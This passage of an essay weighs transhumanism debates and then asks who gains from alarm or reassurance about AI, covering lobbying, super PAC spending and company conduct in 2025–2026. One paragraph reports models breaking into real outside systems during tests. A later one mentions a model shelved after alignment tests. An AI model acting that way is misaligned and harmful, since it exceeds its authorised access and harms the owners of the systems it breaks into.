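Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, argued that equal rights rest on a belief that all people share a human essence, which matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or even intelligence. Transhumanists propose to modify that essence. He asked what rights some people would claim if they made themselves superior, and what rights everyone else would have compared with them.

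In *Transhumanism*, Bostrom (2004) replied that the argument that enhancement threatens equal rights needs three assumptions: that there is a unique human essence, that only those who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. It is hard to define the essence so that all three are true. If it is the capacity for moral agency, a better memory or a longer life would not remove it. If it is something narrower, such as a particular set of genes, it is a poor basis for rights, because a conscious alien capable of acting morally would deserve respect without having any human genes.

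That is a good answer on what justifies equal rights, but Fukuyama also asked what enhanced people would do with their advantages. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, points out that societies already protect people of very unequal abilities from one another. The tallest 90 percent could together kill the shortest tenth, but they don't. Western societies have also extended full moral status to more and more groups, and Bostrom sees no reason why extending it to enhanced people should take that status from anyone else.

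This is only partly reassuring, because being tall brings little power. Fukuyama worries about people who are cleverer and live longer than others, and are perhaps richer as a result. Bostrom himself accepts that discrimination for or against enhanced people could become a serious problem.

Fukuyama made two further points that do not depend on fear. The first is that if some people move ahead, others may have to follow to stay competitive. A student whose classmates all take a memory drug is not entirely free to refuse it. The second is that good and bad traits are linked. He thinks that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and that people without aggression could not defend themselves. This is a reason to be cautious about altering temperament, but a weak reason to oppose other changes, such as stronger resistance to infection.

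His closing image of transhumanists defacing humanity with "genetic bulldozers" adds alarm without evidence. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, whom Bostrom quotes, went much further. They wanted to treat human cloning and all inheritable genetic modification as crimes against humanity, because enhanced and ordinary humans might try to slaughter each other. They called this potential for genocide "predictable", although nobody had created a posthuman or knew how to. Of the bioconservative arguments here, theirs comes closest to fear-mongering. Bostrom thinks enhanced people are more likely to form a continuum with everyone else than to become a separate species.

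### Kass on repugnance

The bioethicist Leon Kass, who later chaired the council on which Fukuyama sat, argued that disgust has a role in moral reasoning. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* is about human cloning, which became a live issue in 1997 after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep. Kass wrote that "revulsion is not an argument," but he thought that in crucial cases it expressed a wisdom people cannot fully put into words. His examples include incest between a father and a consenting adult daughter, and eating human flesh. Few people could give a complete argument against either, but most would not conclude that their revulsion was a mistake.

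Some revulsion, however, is mistaken. Kass concedes that people now calmly accept things that once repelled them, though he adds that this is not always for the better. Revulsion at in vitro fertilisation is an obvious candidate for such a mistake. Disgust feels much the same whether or not it is justified, so people cannot use it to identify the mistaken cases.

Disgust is more useful as a prompt to look for reasons, and Kass gives several. He argues that people who clone themselves or a dead child would be trying to control who the new child is, and might value the child as a replacement or a copy. Someone who feels no disgust can still weigh these reasons.

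Kass was unusually open about overstating the stakes. He told readers that the future of humanity was at stake, and admitted, "I exaggerate, but in the direction of the truth." Yet he was careful about the science, explaining that Dolly's makers had transferred 277 nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one live lamb, and that nobody needed to worry yet about mass production.

Kass was less careful about enhancement. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Kass predicted that technical mastery of human nature would inevitably turn people into contented cows, and cited Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom answers that the novel's rulers deliberately stunt most of their subjects, which is the opposite of enhancing them. Kass may be right that some uses of the technology would degrade people, but he gives little reason to think this is inevitable.

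### Habermas on designed children

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried about the relationship between a genetically designed child and the people who designed her. If parents push their daughter to play the violin, she can argue, refuse, or reproach them when she is older. If they altered her genes before birth to give her musical talent, they would also be expecting something of her, but she could not object at the time or undo the change later.

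In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) says that genetically designing a child blurs the line between what has grown and what someone has made. A girl who learns that another person designed part of her may find it harder to feel that her life is her own. He also thinks that the designer and the designed cannot deal with each other quite as equals. He exempts healing, because a doctor who prevents a disease can reasonably assume that the future patient would agree, while parents who choose genes for a talent such as playing the violin can't assume that their child would.

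Herissone-Kelly's *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement* sets out two replies. The bioethicist John Harris says parents and teachers already shape children profoundly, so if such influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would ever have been autonomous. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who himself opposes enhancement, says no child chooses her own genes, so the designer doesn't take away a choice she would otherwise have had.

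Habermas partly anticipated them. He asks why designed people should not just say "so what?", and accepts that a child who embraces the talent her parents chose is in much the same position as one born into a musical family. That leaves the child who doesn't want the talent. Her complaint would be strong if her parents had fitted her for one career, but much weaker if they had given her a better memory, which helps with almost any plan.

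The argument also doesn't apply to adults who enhance themselves. Herissone-Kelly tries to extend it to them with the example of a runner who has his genes altered so that he can run a four-minute mile, then trains hard and runs one. Herissone-Kelly feels that, in an important sense, the runner would not have run that mile himself, though he presents this as an intuition that still needs defending. It is not obvious why the runner's achievement would be less his own than that of a rival who trained at altitude to change her blood.

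Habermas might be wrong, but he isn't frightening anyone into agreement. His objection would stand even if the genetic treatment were perfectly safe.

### Unequal access and the history of eugenics

The columnist Mary Harrington, who debated the transhumanist writer Elise Bohan at an event for the magazine UnHerd, argues that the transhumanist era began with the contraceptive pill. She says earlier medicine repaired bodies, while the pill interrupted normal fertility for the sake of freedom. In her view, it also helped create a sexual marketplace in which the well-off do well and the poorest women risk becoming commodities. She predicts that a cure for ageing would be prohibitively expensive and would consolidate wealth and power.

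This prediction rests on a familiar pattern, and people can accept it without dreading technology. But it supports public funding at least as well as it supports a ban. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, ask whether the world would be better if nobody had expensive AIDS treatments, given that some people can't get them. They suggest offering enhancement through public health care at an affordable price. Transhumanists disagree about this. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, distinguishes a libertarian wing, often associated with Silicon Valley, from a left-leaning one that wants everyone to share the benefits.

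Public funding would not help with advantages that depend on being ahead of other people. If everyone grew four inches taller, nobody would see better in a crowd. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, thinks intelligence is partly this kind of advantage, and asks what the status of Oxford would be if everybody could go there. But a more intelligent population might also cure more diseases, and cures don't become less useful when everyone has them.

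Susan Levin, a philosopher at Smith College, discusses the history of eugenics in *Playing to lose*, published by Oxford University Press. Transhumanists say they have nothing in common with the eugenicists of the last century because they leave every decision to individuals. Levin replies that this is hard to reconcile with what some of them write elsewhere. The philosopher Julian Savulescu holds that parents have a moral obligation to aim for the child with the best prospects. He and Ingmar Persson also argue that humanity must improve its moral attitudes biologically to avoid extinction, and Levin says such a programme could allow no exceptions. British and American eugenicists, such as Julian Huxley and J. B. S. Haldane, also appealed to the general welfare, and American eugenics came to include laws on sterilisation, marriage and immigration.

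Savulescu says that the law should not enforce the duty he assigns to parents. This is coherent, since most people recognise moral duties they would not want the police to enforce. Levin answers that an argument from total welfare gives no principled reason to stop at persuasion. Her case is strong against compulsory moral enhancement, but weaker against transhumanists who ask only that enhancement be allowed. Bostrom, for example, cites coercive eugenics as a reason to keep governments out of these choices.

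### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suspect that many people oppose enhancement because they favour whatever already exists. They cite a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of the group with reliable service preferred what they had, as did 58 percent of the other group. Fewer than 6 percent of either group chose what the other had.

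The reversal test is a way to check for status quo bias by asking someone who thinks raising a trait would be bad whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is better than any level near it, and they should explain why.

In an invented example, people stay healthy until 70 on average, and a safe, affordable treatment would raise this to 75. An opponent objects that longer lives would make people take life less seriously. Unless the opponent thinks 65 would be better than 70, they must think that 70 is better than both 65 and 75. If the best figure could be any multiple of five from 50 to 110, each equally likely, the chance that it is 70 is 1 in 13.

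The President's Council on Bioethics came close to asking this question. In a report, it worried that a life might lose some of its worth if it lasted too long, then said that it would not want to shorten lives and that the present average was not ideal either. Bostrom and Ord complain that the Council then dropped the subject.

There are several good ways to answer the test:

- **Adaptation.** Evolution has probably set some traits near their best level, such as the size of the heart relative to the body. This is less convincing for lifespan, because natural selection favours reproduction and not long, happy lives.
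- **Transition costs.** Longer lives might mean rebuilding pensions and careers. If that cost 60 units once and the benefit were 2 units a year, the change would take 30 years to pay for itself. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller would fail on these grounds, since it would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious gain.
- **Risk.** Suppose the treatment has a 95 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 5 percent chance of doing 300 units of harm. The expected result is 9.5 minus 15, a loss of 5.5 units. Someone could agree that 75 is better than 70 and still sensibly refuse.

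Bostrom and Ord respond to the argument from risk by saying that surprises can be good as well as bad. If our distant ancestors had debated whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, they could not have foreseen literature or music.

They also offer a double version of the test. Suppose pollution is about to cut healthy lifespan from 70 to 65, and a treatment that permanently adds five years would keep it at 70. Most people would take it. Decades later the pollution clears, and lifespan is about to rise to 75. Hardly anyone would take up heavy smoking to get back to 70. They argue that if 75 is better than 70 in that case, it is also a reason to use the treatment today, when there is no pollution.

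This argument is hard to answer for anyone who thinks 75 is a worse age to reach. It is less effective against worries about safety, because by the time the pollution clears, people have used the treatment for decades and know what it does, whereas people deciding today would not know.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test also gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, including transhumanists' most ambitious goals, because a peak is much more likely to lie somewhere between 70 and 500 than between 70 and 75. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked a way for opponents to meet its burden of proof. Some opponents pass the test easily. Sandel, for example, would welcome a change in the other direction because he thinks parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

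Even so, challenging an opponent with the test is fairer than accusing them of panic. The test suggests that they may be biased, but it also gives them a way to show that they are not.

### Death as the real emergency

Transhumanists raise an alarm of their own, about death. Edwards reports in *How transhumanism dangerously ignores human nature* that the transhumanist politician Zoltan Istvan called death "a technical problem" at a HowTheLightGetsIn festival debate. Istvan asked who in the audience had lost someone they loved, and said transhumanism was a humanitarian project to stop that happening again.

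Istvan's question appeals to grief as directly as Fukuyama's bulldozer metaphor appeals to dread. The case for research on ageing is sound without it. Ageing causes a huge amount of suffering and death, and anyone who supports research on cancer or dementia has a reason to support research on ageing too. But calling death an emergency suggests that a remedy is within reach if people hurry, and Istvan's question is not evidence of that.

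Another speaker, the philosopher Susan Schneider, who described herself as a transhumanist turned critic, doubted one of the proposed remedies, uploading the mind to a computer. She argued that people who did this would die and leave a copy behind. If she is right, faster computers won't help, because even a perfect copy would not be the original person.

The neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín attacked the movement itself, calling it "a death cult" that aims to extinguish the human condition. Blackford finds the same habit in academic writing, where critics treat dissatisfaction with human limits as hatred of humanity. He mentions two bioethicists who said only that they were dissatisfied with human violence and wanted to moderate it. Transhumanists do this too. When Fukuyama joked that they were about the last group he would like to see live forever, Bostrom took him to be wishing for their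 deaths.

### Whether the debate follows the science

Żuradzki, Bystranowski and Dranseika (2025), in *Do Human Enhancement Debates Follow Science?*, checked how far bioethicists rely on current research. They used machine learning to find 1,360 articles on enhancement in seven leading bioethics journals, then traced 10,946 references to journals in different fields. Nearly half were to journals in the natural sciences and engineering.

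The researchers were less impressed when they read samples of these citations in context, because bioethicists often cited a scientific paper to support a broad ethical claim without discussing its findings. The most cited experiment, published in 2015, was the first use of the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos, and it drew only 18 citations. Żuradzki and colleagues describe a "science-fictional" mindset, in which writers imagine parents ordering a child with an IQ of 200. Genetic engineers cannot produce such a child, because intelligence depends on thousands of genes and on the environment.

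The count of 18 is a little less damning than it looks, since many of the articles appeared before the experiment did. Some arguments also don't depend on the latest genetics. Habermas's point about designed children would be the same whether the technology was five years away or fifty. But the science matters a great deal to anyone who predicts a genetic upper class or an end to ageing, because those are claims about what the technology will do.

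### What the public objects to

Surveys suggest that many people object to the purpose of a technology more than to the technology itself. In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 US adults in November 2021, 56 percent thought that widespread use of brain implants to process information faster would be bad for society, and 13 percent thought it would be good. Yet 77 percent favoured implants that would help paralysed people to move. Thirty percent thought that widespread use of gene editing to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease would be good for society, 30 percent thought it would be bad, and most of the others were unsure.

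This is close to Habermas's line between healing and enhancing, though few respondents can have learned it from him. Religion makes a difference too. When Pew asked about similar technologies in 2016, 64 percent of highly religious Americans said editing babies' genes to prevent disease would be meddling with nature. Most of the least religious saw it as no different from other ways people have tried to better themselves.

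### Conspiracy theories about transhumanism

Some people use the word "transhumanism" for a supposed secret plot. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some claimed that a global elite was carrying out this plot by using vaccines to implant microchips or rewrite people's genes, so it could track and control them. A Yahoo News/YouGov poll in May 2020 found that 44 percent of Republicans and 19 percent of Democrats believed that Bill Gates wanted to use vaccination to implant microchips.

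These theories have little in common with Fukuyama's or Habermas's objections. The two philosophers respond to proposals that transhumanists publish openly, and mostly dispute whether those proposals are wise. The conspiracy theorists make the false factual claim that somebody is already altering people without their knowledge. Habermas also set out the case against his own view and admitted his doubts, whereas a committed conspiracy theorist can take every denial as evidence of a cover-up.

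Critics of transhumanism sometimes write about hidden influence. Thomas calls transhumanism an increasingly potent cultural force with growing connections to power, and names people and institutions. Harrington says the transhumanist era is already here, referring to the contraceptive pill, which women take knowingly. Readers can check both claims and reject them if they are wrong. A transhumanist who responds by bringing up microchip conspiracy theories does not address either claim.

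## Who gains from alarm and who gains from reassurance

Claims about hidden influence are easier to check when there are records of it. In the United States, companies must report what they spend on lobbying, and political committees must name many of their donors, so anyone can compare what people say about AI with their political spending.

### The rewards on Andrew Ng's list

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that people can gain in several ways from frightening others about AI. Companies that train large models can push governments for rules that burden their competitors, including those who release models openly. Entrepreneurs can excite investors, because a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Speakers get attention, and companies and legislators can present themselves as protecting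 the public. Some people may also hope to sell help with following the new rules.

Ng also describes how someone could become alarmist without planning to. A person makes a mild statement about danger, receives praise, and says something stronger next time. After a while they feel bound to stay consistent with what they have said. This requires no dishonesty, and it can happen just as easily to people who reassure, such as a commentator who has called the danger imaginary for years.

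Ng adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he would rather argue about a policy's effects. His list therefore shows what people could gain from alarm, but not how many are motivated by that gain.

Alarm about superintelligence plausibly helps AI companies attract investors. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, made this claim in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* in 2023, borrowing an argument about Facebook. According to that argument, alarm over disinformation helped Facebook sell advertising, because advertisers want a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. She argued that a machine that might become superintelligent similarly appeals to investors and future staff.

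By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Its executives were issuing warnings about AI throughout, but the growth doesn't show whether those warnings helped sales. Kahn attributes it partly to demand for the company's coding tools, and revenue could have grown just as much if customers liked the tools and ignored the warnings.

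Not all AI investors think fear helps them, either. That month the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which Baker said was making business difficult and stirring up opposition to data centres. He asked Amodei to present a more positive image, which he would have had no reason to do if he thought fear was raising the value of AI companies.

Campaign groups depend on donors, and sometimes on very few. Weiss-Blatt reports that a $10 million gift from Elon Musk launched the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training. She calls this kind of work "Panic-as-a-Business". In 2021 Musk's foundation supplied €3.5 million of the institute's €4 million in funding. But it's not clear that the money produced the institute's opinions. Musk, who has compared AI to summoning a demon, may have funded people who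 already agreed with him. The better criticism is that a group with such a donor would find it awkward to say that the danger had passed.

Commentators who raise the alarm gain readers, speaking invitations and book sales, and so do their critics. Weiss-Blatt, for example, has published a book about the backlash against technology companies. Editors' preference for bad news probably gives alarmed commentators an advantage, but people on either side can make a living.

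### Sacks against Anthropic

The most serious item on Ng's list is the use of fear to burden rivals. A researcher wrote in The Conversation in 2023 that large companies might want this because nearly everything needed to build ChatGPT was already in published research, so free alternatives would soon compete with it. Sam Altman had suggested that the US government license companies to train AI models, and a rival chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said that licences "are a kinda moat", meaning a barrier to competitors.

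David Sacks made this argument against Anthropic in October 2025, in reply to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. He accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported. Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

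A week later the company's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a Californian law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also said the company would prefer one national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but could not wait for Congress.

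The exemption answers Sacks's charge for start-ups, but a weaker version of the charge still applies to mid-sized rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that complying costs every developer $20 million a year, which is probably far too high for a duty to publish documents. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would lose a fifth of it if the law did not exempt it. Anthropic, at its August 2026 revenue pace, would lose 0.03 percent. A company that had just reached $500 million would lose 4 percent, more than a hundred times Anthropic's share.

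Exempting small companies also does less for those that build on models a larger company has released openly. If a rule led the larger company to stop releasing them, the small companies would suffer even if they were exempt. Amodei said in August 2026 that he wanted rules that leave room for such models, but whether the rules do so depends largely on how legislators write them.

Sacks repeated the accusation that August. He warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn answered that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. That is a fair reply to the claim that regulation kills competition, but it doesn't show what Anthropic wanted.

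Anthropic's later proposals fit the charge of regulatory capture less well. In July, Anthropic (2026) called for governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That power would apply first to the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. A company might still ask for it if it trusted the regulator to approve its own models, but Anthropic had little reason for such trust. Semafor reported that the Trump administration viewed the company as a drag on the country's technological lead, and in June the administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

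Sacks has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Anthropic was hypocritical to express fear while raising and spending billions to advance AI. It also asked whether Sacks was hypocritical to complain of regulatory capture when he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle proposed a model that fits this situation better than dividing people into the honest and the dishonest. Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Neither group had to lie or even speak to the other, and a politician could take the bootleggers' support while repeating the Baptists' reasons.

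The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" model to AI in a 2023 essay. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation shut out start-ups and open-source competitors.

The model is useful, but it can't show that a rule is bad. Closing the shops on Sundays might have been good for public health no matter how much the bootleggers earned. The model is a reason to read a rule's details, because sincere and self-interested supporters often want slightly different rules. Someone worried about catastrophe has no reason to burden a company whose models are too weak to cause one, but a large company worried about competition does. The exemption in SB 53 is therefore what the sincere supporters, the Baptists, would ask for.

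Andreessen's model also applies to his own side. Many researchers sincerely believe that open models and light regulation are best for science and the public. Venture capital firms hold shares in the companies that light regulation would help, and Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to a political network that campaigns for it.

### What reassurance was worth in 2026

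When the public is calm about AI, companies face fewer restrictions, sell their products more easily and meet less resistance to new data centres. Politicians who reassure people about AI can attract campaign money. In the 2026 midterm elections, most of that money passed through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. The figures below for spending on candidates come from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which totals federal filings up to 11 November. The fundraising figures are the networks' own, as reported by Axios in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80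 million* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Some large donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated non-profit |
| Raised | Over $140 million by April | Over $80 million by June |
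| Spent for or against candidates | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |

Reassurance had more money behind it than alarm, but not overwhelmingly more, and larger published totals can be misleading. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies and their backers, but this includes donations from both Anthropic and its opponents. The headline figure in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) is largely cryptocurrency money, over $64 million of which went into a single Senate race in Ohio.

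Anthropic says that its $40 million cannot be used to elect anyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had described the first half as a pledge to candidates. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, since a group that receives $40 million for educating the public can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. After that, the industry largely avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

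Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a close race in November. Estimates of the network's spending on her range from $2.3 million to $4.8 million. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

These results don't prove that reassurance loses votes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans in close races would have lost anyway. Still, candidates who got money for being friendly to the AI industry are much easier to find than candidates who got votes for it.

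### Comparing the motives with the conduct

People who warn about AI mainly for gain are unlikely to give up money to do so. They are likely to advertise how powerful their systems are, keep quiet about their own carelessness, and favour rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. Those who are sincere will probably sometimes accept a financial loss, admit embarrassing facts, and support rules that bind them too.

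Resignations are the clearest test of whether people raise the alarm for personal gain. Coxon left Anthropic two months too soon to keep any shares. On 19 November the company went public in the largest share offering on record, the Associated Press reported, and the stock closed 17 percent up on its first day. Coxon gained fame, which can be worth money, but someone who wanted only fame and money could have had both by waiting until the winter to resign.

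Some OpenAI employees have also made political donations that seem to go against their financial interest. People who named OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 to Bores and two other candidates who favour regulation, according to Inc. (2026), and some backed Guardrails, a small committee that also favours it. By the end of June, Guardrails had received about $742,000, while Leading the Future's main committee had raised nearly $76 million, partly from OpenAI's president. Such donations are good evidence that the donors mean what they say, but they don't show that the donors are right.

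Anthropic's motives for its 2026 disclosures are harder to judge. Between July and September, a few months before it sold shares to the public, the company disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. A cynic could call this advertising, because breaking into a company takes a capable model. But in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic also admitted that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and judged that they had behaved recklessly, which makes poor advertising. Anthropic may instead have disclosed the incidents because American law requires companies to warn investors of serious risks before selling them shares, and because victims or journalists might have revealed the break-ins anyway.

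After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, Kahn reports. In late September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Companies don't usually delay a product to make it sound exciting, so these delays are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI thinks misbehaving models are a real problem. They are not much evidence of a risk of extinction, because a company would hold back a model that strays outside its authorised tasks just to avoid angry customers and lawsuits.

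Several other facts get a lot of attention in this argument and prove very little:

- **Companies that warn of catastrophe keep building AI.** Critics take this as proof of insincerity, and someone who warned only for gain certainly would carry on. But so would someone who sincerely believed that a less careful rival would win if they stopped. That belief is also very convenient for anyone who wants to keep building, which makes it hard to test.
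- **Lobbying has grown.** In the first half of 2026 Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises the Financial Times. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, reports Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. A company would hire lobbyists whether it wanted stricter rules or looser ones, and the totals don't show which.
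- **The heads of rival companies agreed in September to slow down.** Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, list Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis among those who endorsed Amodei's call. Frightened people would want a joint slowdown, because none of them could safely slow down alone. So would competitors who were tired of outspending each other.

### Whether one company can profit from both

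Critics often say that fear raises the value of AI companies and also that it brings them helpful regulation. These effects can work against each other. Suppose a company is worth 100 units, and a frightening announcement persuades investors that its technology is worth 20 percent more. The announcement also creates some chance that the government will block the company's best model, which would halve the company's value. If that chance is 10 percent, the company is worth 114 on average after the announcement. If it is 40 percent, the average falls to 96, less than before the announcement. The company breaks even when the chance is one in three.

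A company that used fear only to impress investors should become quieter as strict rules become more likely. Anthropic instead became more vocal, asking for stronger rules in July 2026, and in September Amodei called for slower development. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes how the industry by then faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. This counts against the view that Anthropic's warnings are mainly a sales pitch to investors, but not against Sacks's theory, since a company that wants strict rules would welcome the prospect of them.

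One way to profit from both effects is to tell investors that the technology is immensely powerful while keeping regulation light. OpenAI has appeared to do this, since Altman has warned of the dangers for years while Brockman helped pay for the campaign against Bores. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it did not direct Leading the Future, and Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees had pressed the company to explain the connection. Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) reports that Brockman told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, and Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026) credits pressure from inside the company. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

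Another way is to say different things to different audiences. The If Anyone Builds It website points out that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and other concerns, but not the threat to humanity's existence. If he were using fear of extinction to win favourable laws, one would expect him to have mentioned it to legislators.

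## What earlier technology scares show

Many people who doubt the warnings about AI argue that people have always feared new technology and have usually been wrong, so current fears about AI are probably wrong too. Philosophers in ancient Greece worried about what writing would do to society, and critics in the eighteenth century thought novels were addictive. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, yet few parents today would mind a child listening to a radio play.

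Earlier technology scares are a reasonable place to start, because someone who knows little about a case can ask how often similar cases turned out badly (the base rate). But the answer depends on which cases are included, and people who compile such lists have reached opposite conclusions.

### Moral panic and technopanic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularised the term "moral panic" in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the Mods and Rockers, two groups of young Britons who clashed at seaside resorts in the 1960s. In his account, the public comes to see a group or an event as a threat to its values. The press portrays it in stereotypes, editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and experts offer diagnoses and cures. People soon forget some panics, but others lead to new laws.

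The sociologist David Garland's *On the concept of moral panic* summarises a standard textbook's five marks of a panic: people are worried, they turn on the supposed culprits, most of society agrees, the alarm exaggerates the threat, and it can rise and fade quickly. The alarm over AI in September 2026 had the first two marks but lacked broad agreement, since the US president was calling the danger a hoax within a week. The two sides disagree about whether the alarm exaggerated the threat. A critic therefore has to work out how dangerous AI is before calling the fear a moral panic, and can't use the label as evidence that the danger is small.

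In an introduction to a later edition, Cohen wrote that calling something a moral panic usually implies that people have exaggerated it, not that it doesn't exist. They may have exaggerated the thing itself or its importance compared with more serious problems. Lennard's complaint about talk of extinction is that it does the latter. In public argument, people have come to use the term less precisely. In a 2007 talk, Garland called it "a way of saying 'no' to the forces of hyperbole". That is useful when newspapers exaggerate, but people can just as easily use the term to dismiss a true warning.

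The policy analyst Adam Thierer applied the idea to technology in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic reaction to new media or technology, especially when young people use it. He thought every technopanic relied on threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would justify. Threat inflation is close to fear-mongering, and a critic has to prove either one by producing the disinterested analysis.

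Thierer's main example is the argument that violent video games make children violent, so the law should keep children away from them. He replies that the evidence for the link is disputed, that other things in a child's life matter, that children react differently, and that there are gentler remedies than a ban. The point about gentler remedies also applies to AI, even for someone who accepts that AI is dangerous. The point about evidence is harder to transfer, because researchers could study millions of children who already played violent games, but nobody can observe a superintelligence before someone builds one.

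Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, grant that calling the reaction to AI a technopanic does not make the technology harmless. They list signs of a panicky article: references to godlike powers or the end times, allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and no discussion of those controls' drawbacks. Ignoring the drawbacks is a fault however great the danger. But calling for sweeping controls is a poor sign of panic, because a calm person with good evidence of a coming catastrophe would do the same.

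### Orben's cycle

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben asked why these scares keep coming back. She named the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever, and divided it into four stages.

A technology scare starts when a technology spreads quickly, as radio did in the United States, where the number of sets rose from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. People assume the technology is changing society by itself and connect it to an existing worry, usually about children. Politicians then take up the worry, because standing up for children wins headlines and blaming comic books for youth crime is easier than improving schools or reducing poverty. They leave scientists to find a solution.

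In the third stage, the scientists start from scratch because they have no general theory to carry over from radio to television, or from television to smartphones. Each generation of researchers first asks whether the technology as a whole harms children in general. Later they ask better questions, such as which children it affects, what content matters, and whether troubled children simply use it more. In the last stage, the evidence comes too late to guide policy, and the public starts worrying about a newer technology.

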